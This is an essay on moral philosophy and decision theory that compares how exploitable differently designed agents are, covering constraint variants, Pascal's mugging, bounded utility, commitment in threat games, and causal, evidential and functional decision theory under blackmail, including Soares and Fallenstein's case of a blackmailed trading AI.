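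A donor might write down 5 francs if his choice were almost certain to count and 7.60 francs if it probably wouldn't, which were the average amounts in the two groups. Suppose he writes down 7.60, and the wheel then shows that his choice counts. The experimenter offers to let him change it to 5 francs for a fee of 1 franc. If he accepts, the experimenter gains a franc, and the donor gets a result he could have had for nothing by writing 5 in the first place. Whether he has lost anything could depend on how much he valued the feeling of generosity. If it was worth a franc to him, he bought it at a fair price.

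### The gangster's coffee

The most common objection to consequentializing is that two theories can agree about what to do and disagree about why. Dreier thought that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are two ways of writing the same thing, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, replies that moral theories also try to explain why acts are right. A consequentialist may think an act is right because it does the most good, and a Kantian may think the same act is right because it respects people.

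Schroeder illustrates the point with a theory that Nozick discussed, which tells agents to maximise the happiness of all living things but never to sacrifice one human being for others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, while the ban on sacrificing people only divides acts into allowed and forbidden. Schroeder thinks it is natural to call only happiness "the good" here, and misleading to combine it with the ban in a single score.

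Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that for some theories even the verdicts don't match. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, but not out of any concern for fairness. On Hurley's reading, Aristotle and Kant think it matters whether people act for the right reasons, so the gangster does the right thing but doesn't act rightly. Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers honestly only out of self-interest, similarly fails to act as duty requires.

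A ranking that includes only the payment for the coffee misses this verdict. We could include the customer's reasons in the outcome, so that paying out of fairness ranks above paying out of self-interest. But Hurley thinks this would copy all of Aristotle's or Kant's theory into the ranking, leaving a theory that is consequentialist in name only.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that all moral theories are the same, but they don't show that the labels determine how exploitable an agent is. If two agents would act identically in every possible situation, an adversary can't do better against one than against the other, even if one acts out of respect for humanity and the other out of greed. To compare how exploitable agents are, then, it is enough to represent what they do. Some philosophers consequentialize for similarly practical reasons. Seth Lazar, for example, translates his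 own deontological theory into a ranking of outcomes to work out which acts it requires when people are uncertain, but he doesn't claim that the ranking explains why those acts are right.

In practice, though, people who act for different reasons rarely have identical policies. Hurley points out that the gangster might leave without paying if he learned that the security camera was broken, and that he would keep the extra money if the barista gave him too much change. An honest customer would do neither. The two would look the same buying coffee in front of a working camera, but a café owner who knew their reasons could predict which of them would steal from her.

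An agent's reasons are therefore useful evidence of how it will act in cases nobody has yet observed. Suppose the mafia threatens to kill five strangers unless an agent kills a sixth, and two agents both refuse. Christopher Howard argued in 2021 that consequentializers have to explain such a refusal by the agent's wish to keep its own hands clean, when the real reason is the worth of the person it would have killed. According to the encyclopedia, they reply that the agent can rank the killing so low because of the victim's worth. The mafia can find out which reason moves each agent by offering to have someone else kill the sixth stranger if the agent pays the killer's fee. An agent that wants clean hands may accept, while one that refused for the victim's sake has the same reason to refuse again.

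## How the form of the utility function and the constraint changes the exposure

A short rule like "never kill with your bare hands" fits many policies. It doesn't specify what the agent should do about a small chance of killing someone, how much the agent should give up to avoid that chance, or whether it matters who does the killing. Anyone building the rule into an agent would have to settle these questions, and the answers would affect which adversaries could exploit it.

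### One rule, six agents

Suppose six agents each follow a version of the rule and otherwise maximise total welfare. Any of them can save a life by giving $50,000 to the clinics.

- The blocked agent doesn't have deliberate strangling among its options. It treats the chance of killing someone with its hands in any other way like any other chance of a death.
- The lexical agent minimises the probability that it will ever kill anyone with its hands, at any cost. It considers welfare only to break ties.
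- The penalty agent counts each killing with its own hands as a loss of $10 million, on top of the $50,000 for the life.
- The threshold agent refuses any act with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone with its hands. Below that, it considers only welfare.
- The guardian applies the $10 million penalty to every bare-handed killing, whoever commits it.
- The downstream agent applies the penalty to its own killings and to any bare-handed killing that someone else commits because of what it did.

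Each agent meets three adversaries. A sorcerer says he has cursed it to kill someone with its bare hands tomorrow, and offers to lift the curse for a fee. The agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. A blackmailer threatens to strangle a stranger unless the agent pays him, and the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he means it. A promoter offers the agent $20 a bout to wrestle 1,000 opponents. In each bout, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent will kill its opponent.

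| Agent | Most it pays the sorcerer | Most it pays the blackmailer | Answer to the promoter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1/200 of a cent | $5,000 | Accepts every bout |
| Lexical | Any sum | $5,000, if its own risk is the same either way | Refuses |
| Penalty | 1 cent | $5,000 | Refuses |
| Threshold | 1/200 of a cent | $5,000 | Accepts bouts singly, refuses all 1,000 at once |
| Guardian | 1 cent | $1,005,000 | Refuses |
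| Downstream | 1 cent | $1,005,000 | Refuses |

A welfare maximiser with no rule would give the same answers as the blocked agent, because none of the three adversaries asks for a deliberate strangling.

### The curse

If the penalty agent pays the sorcerer, it avoids a one in a billion chance of losing $10,050,000, so it would pay up to about one cent. The blocked agent counts only the $50,000 for the life, so it would pay up to 1/200 of a cent.

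The lexical agent would pay everything it has, even $1 million that could have saved twenty lives. If the sorcerer told it to shoot a hundred people instead of asking for money, it would do so, because its rule covers only its hands.

The lexical agent might suspect that paying people who sell curses leads to more curses. It would refuse to pay even a penny if it thought that paying would raise its overall risk, but it would pay any price if it thought that paying would lower that risk by one part in a trillion. The sorcerer therefore only has to convince the agent that paying would lower its risk at all.

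A deontologist could object that an ordinary constraint governs only what an agent does now, so it gives the agent no special reason to pay for protection against what it might do tomorrow. This is a good reply to the curse as it stands. But if the agent also refuses to do anything now that carries the slightest risk of killing, the sorcerer can instead say that the curse will strike the next time the agent moves its hands for any purpose except to pay him.

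Removing an act from an agent's options is much safer than making the agent believe that the act can't happen. A designer might try to protect the blocked agent by making it certain that it will never kill anyone with its hands. The agent would then pay the sorcerer nothing, but it would accept terrible bets. For example, a gambler could offer to pay it $1 if it gets through a year of wrestling without killing an opponent, and to take everything it owns if it doesn't. The agent would accept because it would be certain of winning the dollar.

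### Whose killings count

The blocked, penalty and threshold agents treat the blackmailer's threat as an ordinary threat to a life. Avoiding a 10 per cent chance of losing $50,000 is worth $5,000 to them, and their rules add nothing to that amount because someone else would do the strangling.

The lexical agent would also pay $5,000 if its own chance of killing someone were exactly the same whether it paid or refused. But exact ties are rare. A trip to the bank might slightly change its chance of getting into a fight and killing someone, and the agent would decide on that basis, whatever happened to the stranger.

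The guardian would pay up to $1,005,000, or 201 times as much, because it minds the blackmailer's killing as much as one of its own. The blackmailer could also get it to commit murder by threatening to strangle two strangers unless it strangled his enemy. It would obey if it thought he was more likely than not to carry out the threat. The guardian's aim is a version of Nozick's utilitarianism of rights with a finite price. If that aim had lexical priority instead, there would be no limit to what the guardian would pay.

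The downstream agent gives the blackmailer the same answers as the guardian does, because the blackmailer would kill the stranger in response to its refusal. The two agents differ when the killers aren't responding to the agent. If two stranglers were coming anyway, the guardian would pay up to $20.1 million to stop them, while the downstream agent would pay only the $100,000 that two lives are worth at the clinics' rate. So the downstream agent pays most to killers who make their plans depend on what it does, which is a very bad way to deal with blackmailers.

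The penalty agent has a different weakness, because it values not strangling someone at $10,050,000, the value of 201 lives. A blackmailer can get it to strangle his enemy by convincing it that he will otherwise kill 202 people. The blocked, lexical and threshold agents would refuse however many people he threatened.

### A thousand small risks

The chance that the agent will kill at least one of the promoter's 1,000 opponents is

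1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The blocked agent accepts because each bout earns $20 for the clinics at an expected cost of $5. The penalty agent adds an expected penalty of $1,000 to that cost, so it would accept only if each bout earned more than $1,005. It would require the same amount per bout if the promoter offered them all together, so he gains nothing by offering them separately.

The threshold agent, by contrast, accepts the bouts one at a time, because the risk in each is well below its limit of 1 in 1,000. But it would refuse all 1,000 as a package, even for a very large payment, because the combined risk of 9.5 per cent is about 95 times that limit.

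The promoter can turn this into a true money pump. Suppose the agent signs a separate contract for each bout before any takes place. After eleven contracts, it has about a 0.11 per cent chance of killing someone, which is just over its limit. The promoter then offers to cancel the contracts for a fee, but only all eleven together. Keeping them is forbidden, so the agent pays whatever he asks. It ends up with no contracts and less money than it started with, though it could have refused every offer.

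The agent could protect itself by keeping a running total of its risks and refusing the eleventh contract. But a running total gives strange results when an agent has to take many small risks for good reasons, as courts do.

### Absolute rules under risk

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that nobody can give an acceptable account of how an absolute rule applies to risks. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If a court may not take any risk of doing so, it can never convict anyone. If the rule applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to apply the rule when the probability that the defendant is innocent is above some threshold.

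Huemer objects that thresholds violate a plausible principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. It says that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where one act makes the other dangerous. For example, if cutting either the red wire or the blue wire would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, you should not cut the red wire if you are also going to cut the blue one. One of the threshold agent's bouts doesn't make another more dangerous, so this exclusion doesn't apply to them.

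*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) makes a similar argument with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. Suppose you may kill someone who is attacking others on purpose, but never someone who endangers them innocently. Suppose also that you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10 per cent. For each skier the chance is 6 per cent, so you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.64 per cent, so it seems you may not shoot both. If we judge each shot separately to avoid this result, we have to explain what happens when one bullet would hit both skiers. It would be odd if you were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

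Keeping a running total would at least give a consistent answer, but Huemer thinks it is hopeless for courts. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 10,000. If the chance is close to this limit in each of a million convictions, about 100 innocent people will go to prison. The risk of punishing at least one innocent person is then nearly 100 per cent, so the rule would forbid the whole system. If each juror counted only the risks from his own trials, a juror who had already convicted someone might need stronger evidence than the juror next to him.

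An absolutist might instead limit the rule to what people intend. The rule would then allow the promoter's bouts, because the agent doesn't intend anyone to die. Huemer replies that an agent can also be uncertain whether its intended target is a person. Suppose a blackmailer hides one living captive among 999 lifelike dummies and orders the agent to strangle one of the figures. The agent intends to strangle whichever figure it picks, and that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the captive. The absolutist still has to say whether that chance is too high.

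Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds by applying them to each potential victim separately. If a constraint is based on what each individual is entitled to object to, you may shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 6 per cent chance of being innocent. This would also protect the threshold agent from the promoter. Each opponent faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000 however many contracts the agent signs, so the agent has no reason to pay to cancel them. To exploit the agent, the promoter would have to put the same opponent in all eleven bouts.

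Huemer objects that this view allows an agent to harm many people as long as it chooses them at random. Suppose the threshold is again 10 per cent. A soldier could end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could have a computer randomly pick one of ten enemy cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Either act would save many times more lives than it took. The view forbids the shot but permits the missile, because each inhabitant has only a 10 per cent chance of dying.

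Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that at least one threshold isn't arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house today, but would rather go to a ball game. Assume keeping a promise is better than any non-moral benefit, and breaking one is worse than any non-moral loss. If there is at least a 50 per cent chance that you promised, then for every level of value, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach it, and for some levels it is more likely, so it is hard to see what reason you could have for going to the game. Below 50 per cent, the game gives you the better chance of an innocent and enjoyable afternoon, so the argument no longer rules it out.

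A limit of 50 per cent would let a judge punish people who were almost as likely to be innocent as guilty. Tarsney accepts that this seems far too lax, but he presents the limit only as a minimum, and other principles could require more caution.

Tarsney responds to the skiers case by suggesting that absolutists should judge each choice separately and ignore the total risk. Killing both skiers with one bullet then counts as two choices if you could have shot either of them alone. If you can only shoot both or neither, it is a single choice and too risky. Tarsney admits that this difference is very counterintuitive. The proposal also leaves the threshold agent exposed to the promoter, because his offer to cancel every contract or none is a single choice of this kind.

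Tarsney thinks any absolutist who permits some risk will have to draw an awkward line somewhere. Suppose someone may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Presumably a thousand people may then each take such a risk, and one person may take it a thousand times, or take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. This person is almost certain to kill someone, and it hardly seems worse if exactly ten people will die and we know their names. But an absolute rule forbids killing ten innocent people to save 10,000.

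Huemer would give up absolute rules. If a violation that is certain counts against an act with finite weight W, a violation with probability p can count with weight p × W. The penalty agent works this way. The promoter can't money-pump it, but a blackmailer who threatens 202 people can get it to commit murder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a compromise that Lazar and Lee-Stronach proposed in 2019 and Black in 2020. They keep the penalty finite but limit how much all other considerations can count. Suppose killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000, and saving any number of lives is worth at most 100. No threat could then make the agent do something certain to kill an innocent person. The agent could still drive a car or wrestle for a good enough cause, because a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing lowers its expected utility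 by only 0.1.

This seems to me the most promising way to build an absolute rule into an agent that has to take risks. A blackmailer who threatened enough other people could still get the agent to take nearly a 10 per cent risk of killing someone, but he couldn't get it to do something certain to kill them. The main drawback of this approach is that the agent must treat the value of saving lives as bounded.

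Consequentialists have the same difficulties if they give one good lexical priority over another. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer points out that almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece if we pay for their training. If any such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. A con man could then take all of such an agent's charitable money by claiming he needed it to train as an artist.

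Even without a favourite good, many people would refuse the slightest risk of a huge loss for a small gain. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) discusses Larry Temkin's argument that this attitude conflicts with three other principles taken together. These are that a good enough chance of a small gain can make up for a risk of a small loss, that replacing a lottery prize with an equally good one doesn't change the lottery's value, and transitivity. Someone who gave up transitivity would be in the same position as the professor with his three contracts.

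### Pascal's mugging

A consequentialist with no absolute rules can still behave like the lexical agent if its utility function has no upper or lower limit. The penalty agent pays the sorcerer only a cent because he can't threaten it with more than a fixed loss for each killing. If he could threaten any loss he liked, he could make up for any lack of credibility by threatening a larger one.

This is the idea behind Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in a blog post. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The number is finite, so the problem is separate from the paradoxes of infinity.

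Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) turns the case into a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. Pascal measures utility in happy days of life, and for him twice as many days are always twice as good. The mugger claims magic powers and offers him an enormous reward tomorrow in return for his wallet. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest. If the mugger promises two quadrillion happy days, the expected gain from handing over the wallet is two days, against a loss of one.

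One reply is that larger promises are less believable. Bostrom's Pascal reasons similarly before the mugger mentions magic. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000 livres. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. It protects Pascal completely only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so he must find a promise of a thousand times as many days at least a thousand times less believable. This seems reasonable for money, since nobody carries that much. It is harder to justify for magic, because someone who could create a quadrillion happy days might be able to create a quintillion almost as easily.

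Pascal could also reply that keeping his wallet might bring him an equally large reward, perhaps from another magician who rewards people for turning down muggers. The two possibilities cancel out if they are equally likely, but even a very small difference in probability changes the expected value a lot when the reward is a quadrillion days. The mugger's offer is presumably some evidence in his favour.

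In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would help him plan for future muggings. Someone who calculates that he should give his wallet to a wizard does have reason to check for mistakes.

Refusing all threats doesn't help much. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that an agent committed to this policy would be safe from Yudkowsky's mugger. But Bostrom's mugger makes no threat and instead offers what looks like a trade that benefits both sides.

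*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) gives a version of the mugging without magic. The mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. If buying the pint has even a minute chance of affecting the lives of a vast number of future people, its expected value could be huge. This argument is harder to dismiss than a claim to magic powers, because the claims about the future are plausible and the probabilities realistic.

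An agent could ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simple versions of the policy depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and even sophisticated ones are vulnerable to money pumps. An adversary could describe a 1 per cent chance of ruin as 20,000 different accidents, each with a chance of one in two million. An agent that ignored each one separately would ignore the whole risk. Small risks also add up over time, as they do for the threshold agent.

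### What a bound prevents and what it costs

The other standard defence is a bounded utility function. Suppose an agent gives saving n lives a utility of

u(n) = n / (n + 1,000).

This gets closer to 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Saving one life is worth about 1/1,000, so saving any number of lives is worth at most about 1,000 times as much as saving one. If a mugger has a one in a billion chance of being honest, his offer is worth at most about a millionth of a life. At the clinics' rate, the agent would pay him at most five cents.

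A bound on utility also prevents a kind of money pump. Imagine a ticket with a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so an agent that values every life equally thinks the ticket is worth more than any finite number of lives. Suppose the agent owns such a ticket, and the seller reveals how many lives it will save, then offers to swap it for a new one for $50,000. The agent accepts whatever the number is, because the number is finite.

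The agent can foresee that it will pay $50,000 to replace its ticket with another just like it, so it would pay a smaller sum not to learn the number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Russell and Isaacs (2021) showing that agents with such preferences will sometimes pay to avoid information, and will make series of choices that are certain to turn out worse than others available to them. This doesn't conflict with the four axioms for expected utility, because those axioms cover only prospects with finitely many outcomes, and this ticket has infinitely many. The bounded agent is safe because it can't value any ticket above 1.

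The bound has other drawbacks. The agent prefers a 50 per cent chance of saving 99,000 people to a 49.5 per cent chance of saving all 8 billion people on a planet, because saving 99,000 already has a utility of 0.99 and saving everyone else adds almost nothing.

If the agent treats deaths in the same way, it becomes reckless when many people are already about to die. Suppose 99,000 people are about to die, which has a utility of −0.99. An adversary offers a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of saving them all and a 98 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The agent accepts, because the gamble has an expected utility of about −0.98. The gamble is better by the agent's own standards, so this isn't a money pump, but an outsider who counts lives would regard the agent as extremely exposed.

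The agent may also choose what is worse for everyone. Suppose a million people are in danger. The agent can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a two-in-a-million chance of saving them all. Each person would prefer the second option, because it doubles their chance of survival. The agent prefers the first, because saving one person for certain has a utility of about 1/1,000, while the gamble has an expected utility of about 2/1,000,000.

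An agent with an unbounded utility function that counts every life equally would take the gamble, just as it pays the mugger, because a small chance of a huge benefit can outweigh a small but certain one. So it is hard to protect the agent from muggers without also making it disregard some reasonable preferences of the people it is trying to help.

### Selfish and impartial agents

A bound on utility is easier to accept for a selfish agent than for an altruistic one. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a tiny chance of any sum, however large, because one person can do only so much with money. It is harder to explain why saving one person should matter less because the agent has already saved others. With the function above, the next life is worth only a quarter as much after the agent has saved 1,000 people.

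An agent can care about other people whether or not its utility is bounded, and these two properties affect its exposure to different adversaries. In the table, each demand is small, the threats are believable, and the mugger promises whatever the agent values but has only a minute chance of keeping his word.

| Agent | Threat to the agent | Threat to a stranger | Mugger's huge promise |
|---|---|---|---|
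| Selfish, bounded | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Selfish, unbounded | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Impartial, bounded | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Impartial, unbounded | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Bostrom's Pascal gives up his wallet because he wants more happy days, which could be an entirely selfish desire, whereas Bentham gives up ten pounds because he cares about the Mugger's finger. A bounded utility function wouldn't have protected Bentham, because losing a finger is so minor compared with the loss of thousands of lives that even a bounded agent would give it close to its full value.

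## Whether commitment matters more than moral theory

The answers in that table assume that someone has already made the threat and that the target believes it. But a threatener decides whether to make a threat based on how he expects the target to respond. Alice and Bob's game can end in several ways depending on who can commit to what, even if both care only about money.

### Three solutions to the threat game

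In the earlier example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Pressing Alice's button would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she wants $1,000 not to press it. Suppose each knows that the other is entirely selfish and that nobody else is watching.

If neither Alice nor Bob can commit to anything, we can solve the game by starting from the end, a method called backward induction. Suppose Bob has refused to pay. Alice will have $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she won't press it. Bob foresees this, so he knows he will have $10,000 if he refuses and $9,000 if he pays. He therefore refuses, and Alice gains nothing by threatening him.

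Paying costs Bob $1,000 and the button would cost him $10,000, so he should still pay if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that Alice would press it out of spite.

Now suppose Alice can commit first. She builds a machine that will press the button at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, makes sure she can't stop it, and shows it to Bob. He will have $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so he pays. The $500 cost of pressing the button no longer protects him, because Alice expects him to pay. She could have built the machine even if pressing the button would ruin her too. She could have asked for $9,999, and Bob would still have been a dollar better off paying.

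Finally, suppose Bob can commit first. He gives his bank an irreversible instruction to block all payments to Alice and sends her a copy. If she builds the machine now, she will lose $500 and get nothing, so she doesn't build it. Bob keeps his $10,000 and loses nothing by committing, because Alice never threatens him.

| Who commits | What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Bob would refuse, so a threat is pointless | $10,000 | $10,000 |
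| Alice, and Bob sees it | Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob, and Alice sees it | Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both, and neither sees the other's | The machine presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, study games like this one. They consider conditional commitments, in which a player commits to a response to each thing the other might do. To make the best such commitment, the player picks the outcome he likes best, promises to do his part in it, and threatens to respond to anything else in the way that hurts the other player most. If the threats aren't strong enough to make the other player go along, he tries his next favourite outcome. Alice uses her machine to make this kind of commitment, promising to leave Bob alone if he pays and threatening to ruin him otherwise.

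In a two-player game with conditional commitments, a player provably never does worse by committing first. This isn't true if players can only commit to a single act. Someone who has to announce "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors will lose, but someone who can commit to beating whatever the other player throws will win. With three players, committing first can hurt a player even when commitments are conditional. In one such game, two players have identical interests, but one is in a much weaker position to make threats. If the weaker one commits first, the third player can hold them both to a payoff of 1, whereas they get 2 each if the stronger one commits first.

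These results assume that nobody can break a commitment and that the players commit in a fixed order. Harrenstein and colleagues do not specify how that order is decided, and the order makes a $1,000 difference to Bob.

### The same response from different moralities

As in the case of the dean and his three professors, Bob's reasons don't affect what Alice earns, because her machine checks only whether the money has arrived. Suppose she knows four men who would never pay her. One is an egoist who has blocked his account, one thinks it is wrong to give in to threats, one wants to maximise total welfare and worries about setting a precedent, and one is too proud. She would lose $500 by building the machine for any of them, so she leaves them all alone.

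She also knows three men who would each pay her $1,000. The first is an egoist who never got round to calling his bank. The second is the bare-hands agent, whose rule doesn't mention money. The third is a deontologist who believes he has a duty to keep his children housed. Knowing which of the seven men are consequentialists would hardly help her tell who would pay.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) nevertheless thinks that consequentialists are especially exposed. By this he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's malice created the choice they face. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others set, unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

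Kokotajlo's definition is narrower than the one used here, which allows an agent to rank outcomes by their history. An agent that counts having paid a blackmailer as bad in itself is still a consequentialist in the broad sense, but it may not be a coward. His description does fit Bentham and the egoist who forgot to call his bank, because both take each threat as given and then look for the response that loses them the least.

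### What an agent holds fixed when it chooses

Whether an agent takes threats as given depends on its decision theory, the method it uses to work out what each option would lead to. Two agents with the same utility function and the same beliefs can have different decision theories.

Causal decision theory compares what each act would cause and holds everything else fixed, including other people's past acts and predictions. Evidential decision theory compares how good the news would be if the agent learned it had done each act. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a third method, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. If someone has predicted the decision by computing the same function, the prediction changes with the output.

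They explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither causes the other to show 7,336, but if both are working, it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. They think it makes no more sense for an agent to imagine choosing differently while an accurate prediction of its choice stays the same.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. The causal agent takes both boxes, because it can't change what is already in them, and usually leaves with $1,000. The functional agent takes only the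 opaque box, because it expects an average of $990,000 from a procedure that chooses one box and $11,000 from a procedure that chooses both. The evidential agent also takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains $1 million.

Blackmail has a similar structure if the blackmailer can predict how her victims will respond. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program after starting it. She doesn't want the information published, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

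```
Blackmailer predicts what the agent would do
 ├─ it would pay ....... she starts the program, agent loses $1,000
 └─ it would refuse .... she does nothing, agent loses $0
```

Suppose the agent learns that the program is running. Causal and evidential agents both compare losing $1,000 with losing $1 million, and pay. The blackmailer can predict this, so she blackmails them. A functional agent instead compares the two branches of the diagram. It would refuse even after receiving a demand, and the blackmailer knows this, so she doesn't make one.

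The functional agent doesn't refuse in every case. Let C be the demand, H the harm, and e the chance that the blackmailer mistakes an agent that would refuse for one that would pay. An agent that pays always loses C, and an agent that refuses loses H with probability e. So refusing is the better policy when

e × H < C.

With a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1 million, the blackmailer has to make this mistake less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If she makes it 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and the functional agent refuses, even when it knows that it is one of her mistakes. At 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100, so it pays. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.011 per cent, apparently a misprint.)

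The formula resembles the earlier condition for paying, p × H > C, but there p was the chance that refusing would bring about the harm once the threat had been made. Here that chance is 1, and the functional agent's choice depends on how often it would face the threat at all. Small demands still exploit it more easily than large ones. If the blackmailer asked for $1, refusing would be better only if she made fewer than one mistake in a million, although she would be risking $1 million of her own to gain a dollar.

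### Choosing a policy in advance

A causal agent can see that paying blackmailers will cost it money. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, it would pay up to $1,000 for a binding commitment to refuse, because the commitment would cause her to leave it alone. But it makes this right choice only if it gets the chance to commit before she predicts.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) describes a case called counterfactual blackmail, in which an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains the system's source code and can therefore predict it perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, during which the system can stop it only by sending him $100 million. The researcher is cautious, so he will release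 the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends that the system pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But before any of this happens, the same theory recommends building a system that refuses, because the researcher would then not release his virus. Its recommendations to the designer and the system about the same event conflict, even if both have the same goals.

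Soares and Fallenstein suggest removing the conflict by having the system choose a whole policy, which is a complete set of responses to possible observations, with the best expected result. The policy of paying when the virus appears loses $100 million, and the policy of refusing loses nothing, so the system refuses even if it sees that the virus is out. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless because it picks its policy as if it hadn't yet made the observation.

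Choosing policies isn't always enough, as their case of retro blackmail shows. This time, the researcher already has a copy of the system's original code when the system learns about the scheme. The system can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he knows this. If it rewrote itself to refuse, he could predict that and would give up.

A system that reasons causally won't make itself unable to pay. It regards the copy that the researcher is studying as separate and believes it can't affect what the copy does. If the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, being able to pay reduces the system's loss from $150 million to $100 million. Depending on what it believes about the copy, it might even spend up to $49 million to keep that ability. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the system needs to treat its own decision and the copy's as the same, since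 one algorithm produces both. Functional decision theory does this.

### The letter about termites

Evidential decision theory leads to another kind of loss in a case known as XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then writes to ask her for $1,000. He explains in the letter that he sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay.

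If she follows evidential decision theory, she pays, because given the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she has them. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the rumour has a 1 per cent chance of being true, that is her chance of having termites whether or not she is the kind of person who pays. A person who pays also gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and so loses another $990 on average.

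In the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, an investor faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million in the letter. On average, the evidential investor would lose $99.6 million to the blackmailer and $0.6 million to the scandal.

Causal and functional agents both ignore the letter. The sender doesn't threaten to do anything, so this is closer to fraud than to blackmail. But it shows that an adversary can profit from agents with one decision theory and get nothing from agents with another, even when the agents care about the same things.

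Decision theory may matter for money pumps too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent whom Death will visit tomorrow in one of two cities. Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be, unless the agent chooses by tossing a truly random coin, which would give it an even chance of escaping. An agent that follows causal decision theory and values its life at $1 million won't pay $1 for such a coin. It knows that Death will predict its choice, but it compares its options as if Death's location were already settled, so it acts as if it had at least an even chance without the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares say this mistake could be turned into a money pump, though they don't construct one. If they are right, an agent with a coherent utility function could still be money-pumped because of how it evaluates its options.

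### Refusing when it is too late

Most people would find the functional agent's refusal to pay strange once the threat has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen to them again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. They might well have avoided the blackmail if they had been a different sort of person, but they can no longer avoid it.

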